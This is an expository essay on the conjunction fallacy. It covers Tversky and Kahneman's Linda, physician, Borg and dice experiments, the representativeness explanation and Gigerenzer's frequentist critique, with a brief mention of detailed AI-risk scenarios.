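# The conjunction fallacy, its critics, and whether detailed AI scenarios mislead readers

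## The conjunction rule, the Linda problem and how violations are counted

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a statement with an added condition as more probable than the same statement without it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this error among students and physicians, and attributed it to a habit of judging probability by resemblance. Psychologists have argued ever since over whether people who give this answer are reasoning badly or sensibly answering a question they understood differently from the experimenters. Writers on AI risk took an interest because predictions about AI often come as detailed stories. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned people who read futurists that added detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable.

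### The rule

P(A) is the probability that A is true. Under the conjunction rule, P(A and B) cannot be greater than either P(A) or P(B).

Adding a condition to an event can rule out cases but can't add any, so it can't make the event more probable. For example, two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, and three of these give a total of 10: four and six, five and five, and six and four. The probability of a 10 is therefore 3/36. Only one of those three ways has a six on the first die, so the probability that the total is 10 and the first die shows a six is 1/36.

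The general argument has the same shape. Every case in which A is true is either a case in which B is also true or a case in which B is false, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Neither term on the right can be less than zero, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). By the same argument, it cannot exceed P(B). P(A and B) equals P(A) only when "A and not B" has zero probability, that is, when B is certain to be true if A is. Otherwise, adding B as a condition lowers the probability.

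This argument holds however A and B are related. They may be independent, meaning that learning one tells you nothing about the other, or one may cause the other or make it far more likely. The rule holds in the dice example even though the two conditions are not independent (a six on the first die makes a total of 10 more likely). Tversky and Kahneman add that it also holds in several rivals to standard probability theory, such as belief functions, so rejecting the standard theory is not enough by itself to avoid the rule.

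People sometimes confuse this rule with the multiplication rule, which is a stronger claim:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Here "P(B given A)" is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. Since that number is never more than 1, anyone who obeys the multiplication rule automatically obeys the conjunction rule. The reverse does not hold. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a certain woman is a bank teller, and a 50% chance that she is a feminist if she is one. The multiplication rule then commits them to 5% for "feminist bank teller". If they say 8%, they have broken the multiplication rule and kept the conjunction rule. If they say 12%, they have broken both. (Independence matters only for the shortcut of multiplying P(A) by plain P(B), which is where the idea that the conjunction rule needs independence may come from.)

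To test the multiplication rule, an experimenter has to ask people for numerical probabilities, including a conditional probability, which many find awkward to give. The conjunction rule can be tested just by asking which of two statements is more probable. Most research before 1983 tested the multiplication rule and found that people generally overestimated the probability of conjunctions.

A violation of the conjunction rule can also be detected without knowing the right answer. There is no correct probability that a fictional woman is a bank teller, and people with different background knowledge can reasonably give different figures. The rule only restricts how one person's figures fit together, so it is a rather weak test of good judgment. Someone who gives 90% to "bank teller" and 89% to "feminist bank teller" passes, however unreasonable both numbers are.

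### Linda

Tversky and Kahneman ran the first experiment in Jerusalem in 1974 and described it in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (1981). They gave 184 people four personality sketches, each written to fit the stereotype of an occupation and clash with that of a political party, or the reverse. Some participants ranked by probability a list that included the occupation and the party as separate items. Others ranked a list that included only the combination, such as a cab driver who belongs to the Labor party. On average, the second group ranked the combination as more probable than the first group ranked the item that clashed with the sketch.

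Because those sketches depended on Israeli stereotypes, the two psychologists wrote new ones in English. The famous one concerns Linda, who is 31, single, "outspoken and very bright". She majored in philosophy, and as a student she was "deeply concerned with issues of discrimination and social justice" and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Two statements about her matter here. The first is that Linda is a bank teller, and the second is that she is both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

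Every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is a bank teller, so by the conjunction rule the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. The sketch, however, makes Linda seem likely to be active in the feminist movement and unlikely to be a bank teller.

In the usually cited version, Tversky and Kahneman showed 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia the sketch and just these two statements, and asked them to check the more probable one. Eighty-five percent chose "bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Half the students saw the statements in the opposite order, which made no difference.

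Other groups of students produced similar figures. The 1981 report gives 87% for a group of 86 students who faced the same choice. *On the study of statistical intuitions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) gives 86% for a large sample of untrained undergraduates, with the second statement reworded as "a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement".

### Three kinds of test

Experiments that asked participants to choose between just two statements came late in the research. The 1983 paper sorts its experiments into three types by how obvious it is to participants that one statement contains the other.

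In an indirect test, or between-subjects design, one group judges the conjunction and another judges its constituents, the single statements that make it up. The other two types of test are within-subjects designs, in which the same person judges both. A direct but subtle test puts the conjunction and its constituents on one list without drawing attention to the link. For Linda, the list had eight entries: "bank teller", "active in the feminist movement", the two combined, and five filler statements that were not under test, such as that she is a psychiatric social worker, or that she works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes. A direct and transparent test highlights the relation between the conjunction and a constituent, most simply by showing the two alone, side by side.

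Tversky and Kahneman expected the error to shrink as they went down this sequence, because people who saw "bank teller" both alone and with an addition on the same page should notice the overlap. In the subtle test, 89% of statistically untrained undergraduates still ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". So did 85% of a small group of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. The average ranks were almost the same as in the indirect test, which suggests that seeing both statements didn't help.

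The transparent tests came next. The paper calls them a series of "increasingly desperate manipulations", and some of them lowered the violation rate. The figures below are for the Linda problem only.

| What participants did | Participants | Share violating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked eight statements | 88 untrained undergraduates | 89% |
| Ranked eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
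| Chose the more probable of two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rated both statements on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rated both, with the first reading "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Chose which statement to bet on for an imagined $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rated both statements on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

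The 85% violation rate applies only to one task and one population. Training in statistics had almost no effect on violations when the two statements appeared in a longer list, but reduced them considerably when the statements appeared alone.

The violation rate also depends on how a study treats ties. Someone who thinks a bank teller with Linda's history is certain to be a feminist should judge the two statements equally probable, which the rule permits. If forced to check one box, such people could check either, and an experimenter would wrongly count half of them as violators. A rating scale avoids this problem because participants can give both statements the same number. The 82% rate on the plain rating task counts only people who rated the conjunction strictly higher, so ties cannot explain much of it. Ties were more common in the "whether or not" version, where 57% rated the conjunction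 higher, 16% rated it lower, and the remaining 27% must have given both statements the same rating.

### What a comparison between groups can show

Suppose Ann sees only "bank teller" and gives it a 10% chance of being true of Linda. Ben sees only "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" and gives it 20%. They disagree about Linda, but neither has broken the conjunction rule, because each rated only one description. If asked about the other description, Ann might well have said 5%, and Ben might have said 30%.

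If the two groups are large and alike, and everyone in them holds estimates that obey the rule, the average for the conjunction should not exceed the average for the constituent, apart from chance variation. When it does by a clear margin, something is wrong with how people like these arrive at their estimates, but we can't tell which individuals made the error. Kahneman and Tversky made this point about a different between-subjects experiment, on how people generalize from an interview with one prison guard. They granted that no particular judgment in it could be called erroneous, but still thought it reasonable to infer an error when the comparison gives a result that most people would find untenable.

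The two findings therefore need separate names. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman use "conjunction fallacy" only for a violation by a person who compares the statements directly. They call a violation inferred from a comparison between groups a "conjunction error". "Conjunction effect" is also a name for the difference between groups, but the 1981 report and *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) both use it for results from either design.

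The between-subjects design has advantages of its own. A physician or political analyst usually has one event in mind and no list that sets it beside a broader one. Tversky and Kahneman therefore argued that indirect tests may give a more realistic view of everyday reasoning, and they used one in their experiment with professional forecasters. Seeing both statements together can also act as a hint. Researchers need separate groups to find out how a detailed description affects people who see nothing else, although showing that individuals contradict themselves requires the same people to judge both statements.

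### When a violation counts as a fallacy

Even a direct violation might not be a reasoning error, because the participant may have understood the question differently than intended or the experimenter may have misread the answer. In an early study by Tversky and Kahneman, people judged an athletic young man more likely to be a gym teacher than a teacher. Strictly speaking, every gym teacher is a teacher, but in ordinary talk "teacher" can easily mean a classroom teacher, and Tversky and Kahneman accepted that this result might reflect no error.

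So they set a criterion. They use the word fallacy "as a psychological hypothesis, not as an evaluative epithet", and the hypothesis concerns what people would say afterwards. A judgment is a fallacy when most of those who make it are disposed, after a suitable explanation, to accept that:

- they made a non-trivial error, and would probably have made it again in similar problems;
- the error was conceptual, and not just a matter of wording or technique;
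- they should have known the right answer, or a way to find it.

People who had only misunderstood the question would be expected to protest instead that they knew the answer all along.

The best evidence that violations meet this standard comes from trained people. For the 1981 report, Tversky and Kahneman interviewed 36 graduate students who had taken part in the ranking study and presented them with the argument from set inclusion. More than two thirds said that they had ranked the conjunction higher, gave some version of resemblance as their reason, and agreed after reflection that they had been wrong. Two held that a probability ranking need not respect class inclusion, and only one claimed to have misread the question. A researcher who presents a student with a proof is not neutral, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that the interview may have pushed people towards the rule. In a group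 discussion, physicians who had made the same error with lists of symptoms did not defend their answers either, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

Untrained students are a harder case. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish errors of application, where people accept a rule but fail to use it, from errors of comprehension, where they do not recognize that the rule is valid. When the conjunction rule was stated abstractly, 81% of untrained students endorsed it. Only 43% of untrained undergraduates endorsed the same kind of argument about Linda, compared with 83% of psychology graduate students, and many of the untrained kept their original answers. The 1983 paper describes their reaction more mildly, reporting that most untrained participants did not try to defend their answers. One who had granted that the rule was valid explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

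That remark could come from someone who sees the mistake but isn't bothered by it, or from someone who never thought the question was about mathematical probability. So the criterion, taken literally, fits the graduate students better than the undergraduates who produced the 85%. Someone who is unmoved by the explanation may have failed to grasp the rule or may have been answering a different question, and the criterion alone is not enough to determine which.

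Later work on Linda is similarly ambiguous. Charness, Karni and Levin, in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found significantly fewer violations than the 1983 paper when they offered participants mild incentives. The rate fell dramatically when participants could consult each other, especially when groups grew from two people to three. Charness, Karni and Levin took this as a reason to doubt that the error matters much in real economic decisions. One member of a group may spot that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers and the others may see the point at once, which is how people should behave if the original answer was a fallacy in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. But a group can also agree on what the question means, which would also lower the rate of violations.

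## The view that people judge probability by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman propose that people who are asked how probable something is often judge how well it fits instead. On this account, people compare Linda with their images of a bank teller and a feminist bank teller, and call the closer match more probable. The technical term for this fit is representativeness, which means how closely a person or event resembles the typical case of a category or the expected product of a process. The second part of the definition extends the idea beyond stereotypes to cases such as an election result that fits what people believe about a country's politics.

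### How added detail can improve the fit

Resemblance doesn't obey the conjunction rule. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this with shapes, noting that a blue square can be more similar to a blue circle than to a circle, because "blue" adds a feature that the square shares. Similarly, "bank teller" has little in common with Linda, but "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" includes something that suits her very well. It is correct to say that Linda is more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, but it is a mistake to use that answer for a question about probability, because the detail that improves the match also excludes every bank teller who isn't a feminist.

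To measure resemblance separately, Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 undergraduates to rank the eight statements about Linda by how closely she resembles the typical member of each class. Eighty-five percent ranked "active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", and ranked that above "bank teller". A second sketch described Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and was good at mathematics in school. Eighty-seven percent ranked "accountant" above "accountant who plays jazz for a hobby", and ranked that above "plays jazz for a hobby". The average resemblance ranks correlated almost perfectly with the average ranks from people asked about probability, at .98 for Linda and .96 for Bill (1 would be a perfect match).

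These correlations are slightly weaker evidence than they look. Each covers just eight statements, and almost any theory would predict similar rankings by resemblance and by probability for most of them, since whatever is typical of a person is usually also likely. The informative pair is the conjunction and its unlikely constituent, which resemblance and the conjunction rule put in opposite orders. Across both sketches and all levels of training, 88% of participants ranked that pair by resemblance.

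Changing the sketch gives stronger evidence. When Tversky and Kahneman cut Linda's description down to "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the conjunction as less probable than either of its parts. So the wording of the statements alone can't produce the usual result. The error also became less common when the two parts clashed. People judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part, even though being bored by music fits Bill's sketch.

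People may rely on resemblance because it is easy to assess and usually a decent guide, since common things tend to be typical. But a very specific description can be typical of a group and still fit few of its members. Of 105 Stanford undergraduates, 68% said it was more representative for a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. When asked which group contained more women, 78% of another 102 students chose the women over 135 pounds. So people can tell typical from common, at least when the question is plainly about numbers. The 1981 report claims only that resemblance strongly influences intuitive judgments of probability without completely controlling them.

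### Attempts to make the error go away

After 85% of students chose "feminist bank teller" from a list of two, Tversky and Kahneman looked for explanations other than a reasoning error. The students might have found the choice too trivial to take literally and read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Asking people to rate each statement should make that reading less likely, because it makes sense to rate two statements even if one includes the other. Almost as many people still rated the conjunction higher. The average ratings out of nine were 5.6 for the conjunction and 3.5 for "bank teller".

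Next they gave 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of those. The second was that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of the students more. This is probably the most direct sign that people accept resemblance as a reason, although the experimenters wrote the argument.

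The wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", which brought the rate down to 57%, seems to have made the statement fit Linda better just by mentioning feminism. When separate groups rated one version each, the averages were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for the "whether or not" version and 4.5 for the conjunction. The first two versions cover the same women, yet the second was rated higher. Tversky and Kahneman also thought some participants might have taken "whether or not" to hint at a weak leaning towards feminism. If so, part of the 57% comes from people who read the statement differently than intended.

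The imagined $10 bet lowered the violation rate about as much, to 56%. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that a bet makes people think about when they would be paid, and that some of them then notice that a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does. The statistically trained graduate students, 36% of whom violated the conjunction rule, were the only group that gave "bank teller" a higher average rating than "feminist bank teller" (3.8 against 3.5).

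Training helped only when the two statements appeared alone, so Tversky and Kahneman concluded that training leaves the impression of resemblance intact and helps people see that the conjunction rule overrides it. They compared untrained adults to young children who watch someone pour water from a short glass into a tall one. The children partly understand the argument that the amount of water stays the same, but they don't treat it as decisive, and the tall glass still looks to them as if it holds more.

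This account can fit almost any violation rate after the fact, because it combines an impression with a rule that may or may not override it. Tversky and Kahneman list factors that affect whether it does, such as how obvious the overlap is and how much training people have, but they give no way to calculate the rate in advance.

### Physicians, tennis and dice

To test whether the effect was limited to personality sketches, Tversky and Kahneman gave problems of the same design to 103 internists in the Boston area. One problem described a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lung after gallbladder surgery and asked the internists to rank six entries by the probability that she would experience them. Shortness of breath is typical of such a patient, and partial paralysis is very atypical. The list included partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath.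 Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% ranked the pair as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone, and the rate was at least 73% in every problem. When 32 other physicians ranked the same lists by how representative each entry was of the condition, their average ranks correlated above .95 with the probability ranks in every problem.

An internist might have taken "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptom, which would be strange for someone with a clot in her lung. But the instructions said that the patient could have more than one of the conditions. The questionnaire also ended by asking what participants had assumed, and 60 of the 62 physicians who got this question said they had allowed for other symptoms. They answered afterwards, with the instructions in front of them, so this isn't perfect evidence, but it makes it hard to believe that this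 misreading was widespread.

Tversky and Kahneman next tested predictions about sport, because people are used to thinking of matches as partly a matter of luck. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg's fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people imagined that he had reached the 1981 final and ranked four outcomes by probability. Seventy-two percent ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". Winning the match fitted their idea of Borg better than losing a set did. To check how people understood the statements, Tversky and Kahneman showed 56 Stanford students possible set-by-set results and asked which statements each result was consistent with. Nearly all of them used the ordinary meanings, so they counted a match in which Borg lost both the first set and the title as one in which he lost the first set.

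The Borg problem also helps answer a subtler objection, that people may be judging how likely Linda's history is if she is a feminist bank teller, instead of how likely she is to be a feminist bank teller given her history. Her history could be more common among feminist bank tellers than among bank tellers in general, so their ranking would break no rule. This reading makes no sense for Borg, since nobody would estimate his chance of reaching the final from how the final turns out. Wolford (1991) argues that some problems do lead people to answer the reversed question, but accepts that the Borg and dice problems are clearly about future outcomes.

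More recently, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues reported in *Broken Physics* that people committed a conjunction fallacy when they watched videos of physical events and judged what would happen. This task is very different from the bank teller problem, which draws on social stereotypes.

The dice bet avoids both "and" and "probable". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and the experimenter rolls it 20 times. The bettor picks one of three sequences and wins $25 if it turns up on successive rolls:

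- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with an extra green in front, so whenever the second turns up, the first does too. On any given run of rolls, the probabilities are

P(RGRRR) = (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) = 2/243, or about .0082

P(GRGRRR) = (1/3)⁴ × (2/3)² = 4/729, or about .0055.

Each sequence can start at many points in twenty rolls, which raises its chance of appearing at least once to about 12.5% for RGRRR and 8.1% for GRGRRR. Picking the longer sequence cuts the chance of winning by about a third. Still, 65% of the 125 students who played for real money picked it, as did 62% of those who only imagined the payoff. Green is the more likely color, so the extra green makes the longer sequence look more like what this die would produce.

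A charitable explanation is that some participants were betting on color counts and ignoring the order. The chance of one green and four reds in five rolls, in any order, is 5 × 2/243, or about .041. The chance of two greens and four reds in six rolls is 15 × 4/729, or about .082. For someone who understood the bet this way, the longer option was twice as likely.

The instructions don't support that reading, but people could easily adopt it by mistake, and the follow-up experiments don't rule it out. In one of them, 63% still preferred the longer option when it was RGRRRG, which visibly begins with RGRRR. But RGRRRG also has two greens and four reds, so color counts would favor it just as strongly. In another, 76% of 88 students endorsed the argument that RGRRR must occur whenever GRGRRR does. That argument makes it clear that order matters, so it would correct a misreading as readily as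 an oversight. The dice bet does show that people can prefer the less probable option when no one has used the word "probability", but it is weaker evidence that they knew which bet they were making.

If judging by resemblance causes errors about both people and chance, the same individuals should tend to make both kinds. Marshall and Meins (2026) tested this in three preregistered studies, reported in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*. In their chance task, a single player might have two blue chips and eight red ones and need to draw a blue. The opposing team has one player with the same mix and another with eight blue chips and two red, and both must draw a blue. The single player's chance is .2 and the team's is .2 × .8 = .16, so anyone who backs the team commits the fallacy.

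Adults who made more errors with the chips also made more errors about people, as the resemblance account predicts. Among children, the two kinds of error were correlated at ages 10 and 11 but not earlier, which is consistent with judging by resemblance being a habit that depends on learning what is typical. But asking adults to think aloud reduced only their errors about people, so the two kinds of error probably don't have all the same causes.

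The theory also fits the chips less well. They don't resemble anything in the way Linda resembles a feminist, so to apply the theory, researchers have to treat a likely draw as a "representative" one. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman required that judgments of representativeness not rest on impressions of probability, because otherwise representativeness couldn't explain those impressions. Counting likely draws as representative comes close to violating that condition.

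### Causes and motives

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a second mechanism for cases where the added detail helps to explain the other part of the conjunction but doesn't fit a description of the person. They told 115 students that a Mr. F. had been picked by chance from a health survey of men of all ages in British Columbia. Fifty-eight percent judged it more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55 than that he had had one or more heart attacks. The students had no description of Mr. F. to compare with these statements, but being over 55 makes a heart attack easier to believe.

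An invented example shows how this could mislead someone. In a group of 100 men, 30 are over 55. Six of those 30 have had a heart attack, and so have two of the younger 70. That means 8% of all the men have had a heart attack, and 6% are over 55 and have had one. Among the men over 55, however, the rate is 20%. If thinking about older men brings that 20% to mind, it can raise the estimate for the conjunction above 8%.

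To test this, Tversky and Kahneman split the two facts between two unrelated men. People now chose between "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" and the same statement with "and Mr. G. is over 55 years old" added. Each fact was as probable as before, but Mr. G.'s age doesn't help explain Mr. F.'s heart attacks, and the violation rate fell to 29%. Such a big drop from a small change is good evidence that the link between the facts matters, although the link can't explain why 29% still got it wrong.

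Participants might simply have answered a different question, namely how common heart attacks are among men over 55. In a version that asked for percentages, 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one. The average estimate for the combination among these violators was 45%. A new group who were asked directly about heart attacks among men over 55 gave an average of 59%. Tversky and Kahneman inferred that the violators had not just swapped one question for the other, and suggested that the higher figure had acted as an anchor. But a mixture of people who had swapped the questions and people who hadn't could also average 45%, so this doesn't rule out misreading for everyone. (Asking how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage, reduced violations to 25%.)

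A link between the parts of a conjunction can even make it seem more probable than either part. Ninety-six Stanford students read about a runner named Peter, whose best mile that season was 4:06. Of these students, 48% thought he was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one. The two outcomes are linked because a fast second half would explain a fast mile, which in turn suggests a fast second half.

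Adding a motive seems to have the same effect as adding a cause. In another problem, a Mr. P., who runs an import-export company and has a conviction for smuggling, is under police investigation. One group of students ranked several possible findings by probability, including that he had killed one of his employees. A second group saw the same list, except that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Twenty-three percent of the first group ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr. P. was a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second. No individual contradicted themselves, because each group saw only one version. But Mr. P. could have killed an employee for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defense, so the version that names a motive cannot be more probable.

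In similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tended to have this effect when it gave a reasonable explanation, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't the first to come to mind. Mentioning a motive that everyone has already thought of adds little. They used the same pattern, a possible cause joined to an outcome, when they asked professional forecasters about a Russian invasion of Poland.

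### Problems built to produce errors

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they constructed their problems to elicit conjunction errors, and that the results therefore don't give an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. They wrote the sketches and picked the symptoms so that one detail would fit and the other would clash. The 91% rate among internists comes from problems designed this way, so it doesn't show how often physicians make the same error with ordinary patients. Tversky and Kahneman defend the method by comparing it to research on vision, where illusions help explain how people see without implying that they usually see badly.

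They also argue that the underlying bias could be more common than outright violations of the rule. If people overestimate whatever fits well or comes to mind easily, a violation will appear only when the overestimate is large enough to make the conjunction seem more probable than its constituent. An experiment on words illustrates the size of the bias. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, which includes all of the "-ing" words, and the median was 4.7. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of. Students could list an average of 6.4 of them in a minute, but only 2.9 of the broader kind. The estimates would need a correction by a factor of about three to remove the contradiction, or about six if people also believe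 that only half of the words with "n" in sixth place end in "-ing".

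## The view that questions about frequencies remove the error

Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that asking people to count reduces the conjunction fallacy. In the health survey problem about age and heart attacks, the violation rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage. Psychologists call this a frequency format, meaning "how many out of 100 such people are...?" in place of "how probable is it that...?"

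The error was also less common among students who had to estimate how many of the men were over 55 before they estimated the combination, which made them consider each part separately.

| Share violating the rule | Not asked about men over 55 | Asked about men over 55 first |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% of 147 students | 31% of 159 students |
| "How many of the 100" | 25% of 117 students | 11% of 360 students |

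Adding the extra question reduced the error nearly as much as asking for counts instead of percentages, and doing both gave the lowest violation rate in the 1983 paper. Training helped here too. Of 62 advanced undergraduates who had taken at least one statistics course, 28% made the error in the original percentage version.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that both changes encourage extensional reasoning, or reasoning about which cases a statement covers, so that people see a smaller set inside a larger one. Someone who has just written that eight of the 100 men have had a heart attack can picture those eight, and it's then fairly obvious that there can't be twelve older men among them. The rule may be easier to see when people think about groups than when they think about one person's properties. That might be why so many people still got the Linda problem wrong when they had to bet on it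 or read a more explicit wording.

In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler reported two experiments in which the error became much less common when he asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who became a persistent critic of Tversky and Kahneman, cited the Linda results in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). The error rate on the Linda problem fell from 91% to 22% when Fiedler asked about 100 people who fit Linda's description, and from 83% to 17% when he varied the size of the group.

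The answer format could explain part of this drop. Fiedler's participants ranked the statements by probability, but the count questions let them give two statements the same number. Someone who thought the two equally likely could be counted as making the error only in the ranking task. But ties probably don't explain most of the drop, since the error was almost as common on Tversky and Kahneman's rating scale, which allowed ties. The health survey doesn't have this problem, because students gave numbers in every version.

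Fiedler also drew some participants' attention to the conjunction rule before they started, and this made no difference. That result may not count against the idea that frequency formats work by making the logic clearer, because most untrained students already accept the rule when they see it stated abstractly. They seem to miss that it applies to the problem in front of them, and a reminder of the abstract rule may not help with that.

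### Whether a single event can have a probability

Gigerenzer used these results to argue that people who choose "feminist bank teller" have not made an error. His argument combines a claim about what probability means with a claim about how people think, and either could be true without the other.

The claim about meaning comes from frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in some class, or in a long run of repetitions, that turn out a certain way. A frequentist can say how probable a total of 10 is with two dice, because people can roll dice repeatedly. But Linda is one woman, who either is a bank teller or isn't. The mathematician Richard von Mises wrote that the "probability of death" of a single person "has no meaning at all for us", and he said the same about whether Germany would ever be at war with Liberia. If he was right, probability theory doesn't apply to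 the Linda problem, so no answer to it can violate the theory.

One reason for this view is that every person belongs to many classes. Linda is a woman of 31, a philosophy graduate and a former protester, and the share of bank tellers may differ among these classes. As Gigerenzer (2001) pointed out, a question about a single event doesn't specify the class, so people have to fill one in.

In 1991 Gigerenzer granted that the popular answer violates Bayesian theory, in which probabilities measure how strongly someone believes something. He repeated this in a 1993 chapter, which Collins quotes at length in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. There Gigerenzer says that the choice is not a violation if the person is a frequentist but is one if the person is a subjectivist, and that the question is "open otherwise".

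A subjective Bayesian would reject the claim because inconsistent beliefs can cost money even when the event happens only once. Suppose someone thinks $2 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and $1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if she is a bank teller. They should be willing to buy the first ticket for $2 and sell the second for $1, which leaves them $1 down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, they collect $10 and pay out $10. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they collect nothing and pay out $10. If she isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays. So they lose at least $1 whatever is true of Linda, even if, as a frequentist might argue, these prices aren't probabilities.

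Uncertainty about which group to count Linda in doesn't make the popular answer correct either. In any group that includes her, feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers, so people could prefer the conjunction without error only if they had different groups in mind for the two statements.

In 1996 *Psychological Review* published a reply to Gigerenzer, his response, and a postscript from each side. In the reply, *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) called his position "normative agnosticism" because it seemed to set no standard for judgments about single events. They suggested that it would be a mistake to give a probability of .99 to both an event and its opposite. They added that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call the opposite judgment an error even if nobody can put a number on either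 probability.

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that a sensible person might say that a dying patient is more likely to die within a week than within a year, because they would take the question to compare the next week with the rest of the year. Otherwise the question would make little sense. This is a fair point about how people interpret questions. But on that reading the two periods don't overlap, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply, and the example doesn't show that the rule fails for single events.

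Kahneman and Tversky had also noted that ordinary people talk about the chance of rain on Sunday or of a candidate winning a nomination. Gigerenzer found it "exceedingly puzzling" that they would appeal to people's intuitions to prove those intuitions wrong. The appeal makes more sense given Kahneman and Tversky's definition of a fallacy, which depends on what people accept after an explanation. People who talk about the chances of one-off events, and who agree with the conjunction rule once someone explains it, are breaking a standard they accept.

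In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, the philosopher Peter Vranas gives a milder reading, in which Gigerenzer accepts that there are norms for judging single events and objects only that psychologists took them for granted. That position is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the common choice in the Linda problem is correct. It is also weaker against the conjunction rule than against more demanding norms, because the rule requires little more than the fact that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

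### Whether people reason better with counts

Even a committed Bayesian could agree with Gigerenzer that people find counts easier to think about than probabilities of single events. Gigerenzer suggested that the untrained mind distinguishes single cases from frequencies much as a frequentist statistician does, and predicted that people's answers would change dramatically when the question asked for frequencies. Fiedler's results fit this prediction. According to Gigerenzer, Fiedler found the same effect with the dice problem, so it isn't limited to descriptions of people.

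A medical problem that Gigerenzer took from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby shows how counts can make a calculation easier. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test detects every case, but it also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 2%.

The same answer takes almost no work to find with counts. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so about one in 51 people who test positive has the disease. Cosmides and Tooby found that 12% of Stanford undergraduates reached this answer in the single-event version and 76% in a frequency version. The frequency version also supplied some information missing from the original, but Gigerenzer reports that further tests showed most of the improvement came from the change of format.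 When students also marked the sick people and the positive tests on a page of 100 squares, 23 out of 25 got it right.

One proposed explanation is evolutionary. *Reasoning with frequencies vs. reasoning with probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Gigerenzer's 1994 work for the idea that our ancestors encountered only frequencies, such as finding good hunting on six visits out of ten. Kahneman and Tversky called a similar proposal by Cosmides and Tooby speculative. They thought the medical result had the same cause as their own result, which was that counts make it easier to see when one group is part of another.

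The health survey is a problem for any explanation based on the difference between single events and frequencies. A percentage of the men in a survey is already a frequency, and no version of the problem asked about a single man. Yet 65% of students violated the rule when they answered in percentages. Gigerenzer has a partial answer, because his work with Ulrich Hoffrage found that absolute counts help people with problems like the medical one and percentages don't. They explained that counts require fewer mental steps. But comparing two percentages takes no more steps than comparing two counts, so this explanation doesn't obviously apply to the health survey. It also doesn't explain why a question about men over 55 more than halved the error rate while students were still using percentages.

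### When people see only one of the statements

By 1996 the two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggested. Gigerenzer said there was "no doubt" that frequency judgments can also go wrong, and complained that his opponents had attributed the opposite view to him. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that asking about frequencies often reduces the error, and pointed out that they had discovered this themselves. The two sides still disagreed about why it does.

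Gigerenzer argued that resemblance couldn't explain the drop, because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller just as much when people are asked for counts. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people still start from resemblance, but correct their answers when they notice the overlap. They therefore predicted that asking for counts would help only people who see both statements. If the error occurred only in judgments about single events, asking for counts should also remove it when separate groups judge one statement each.

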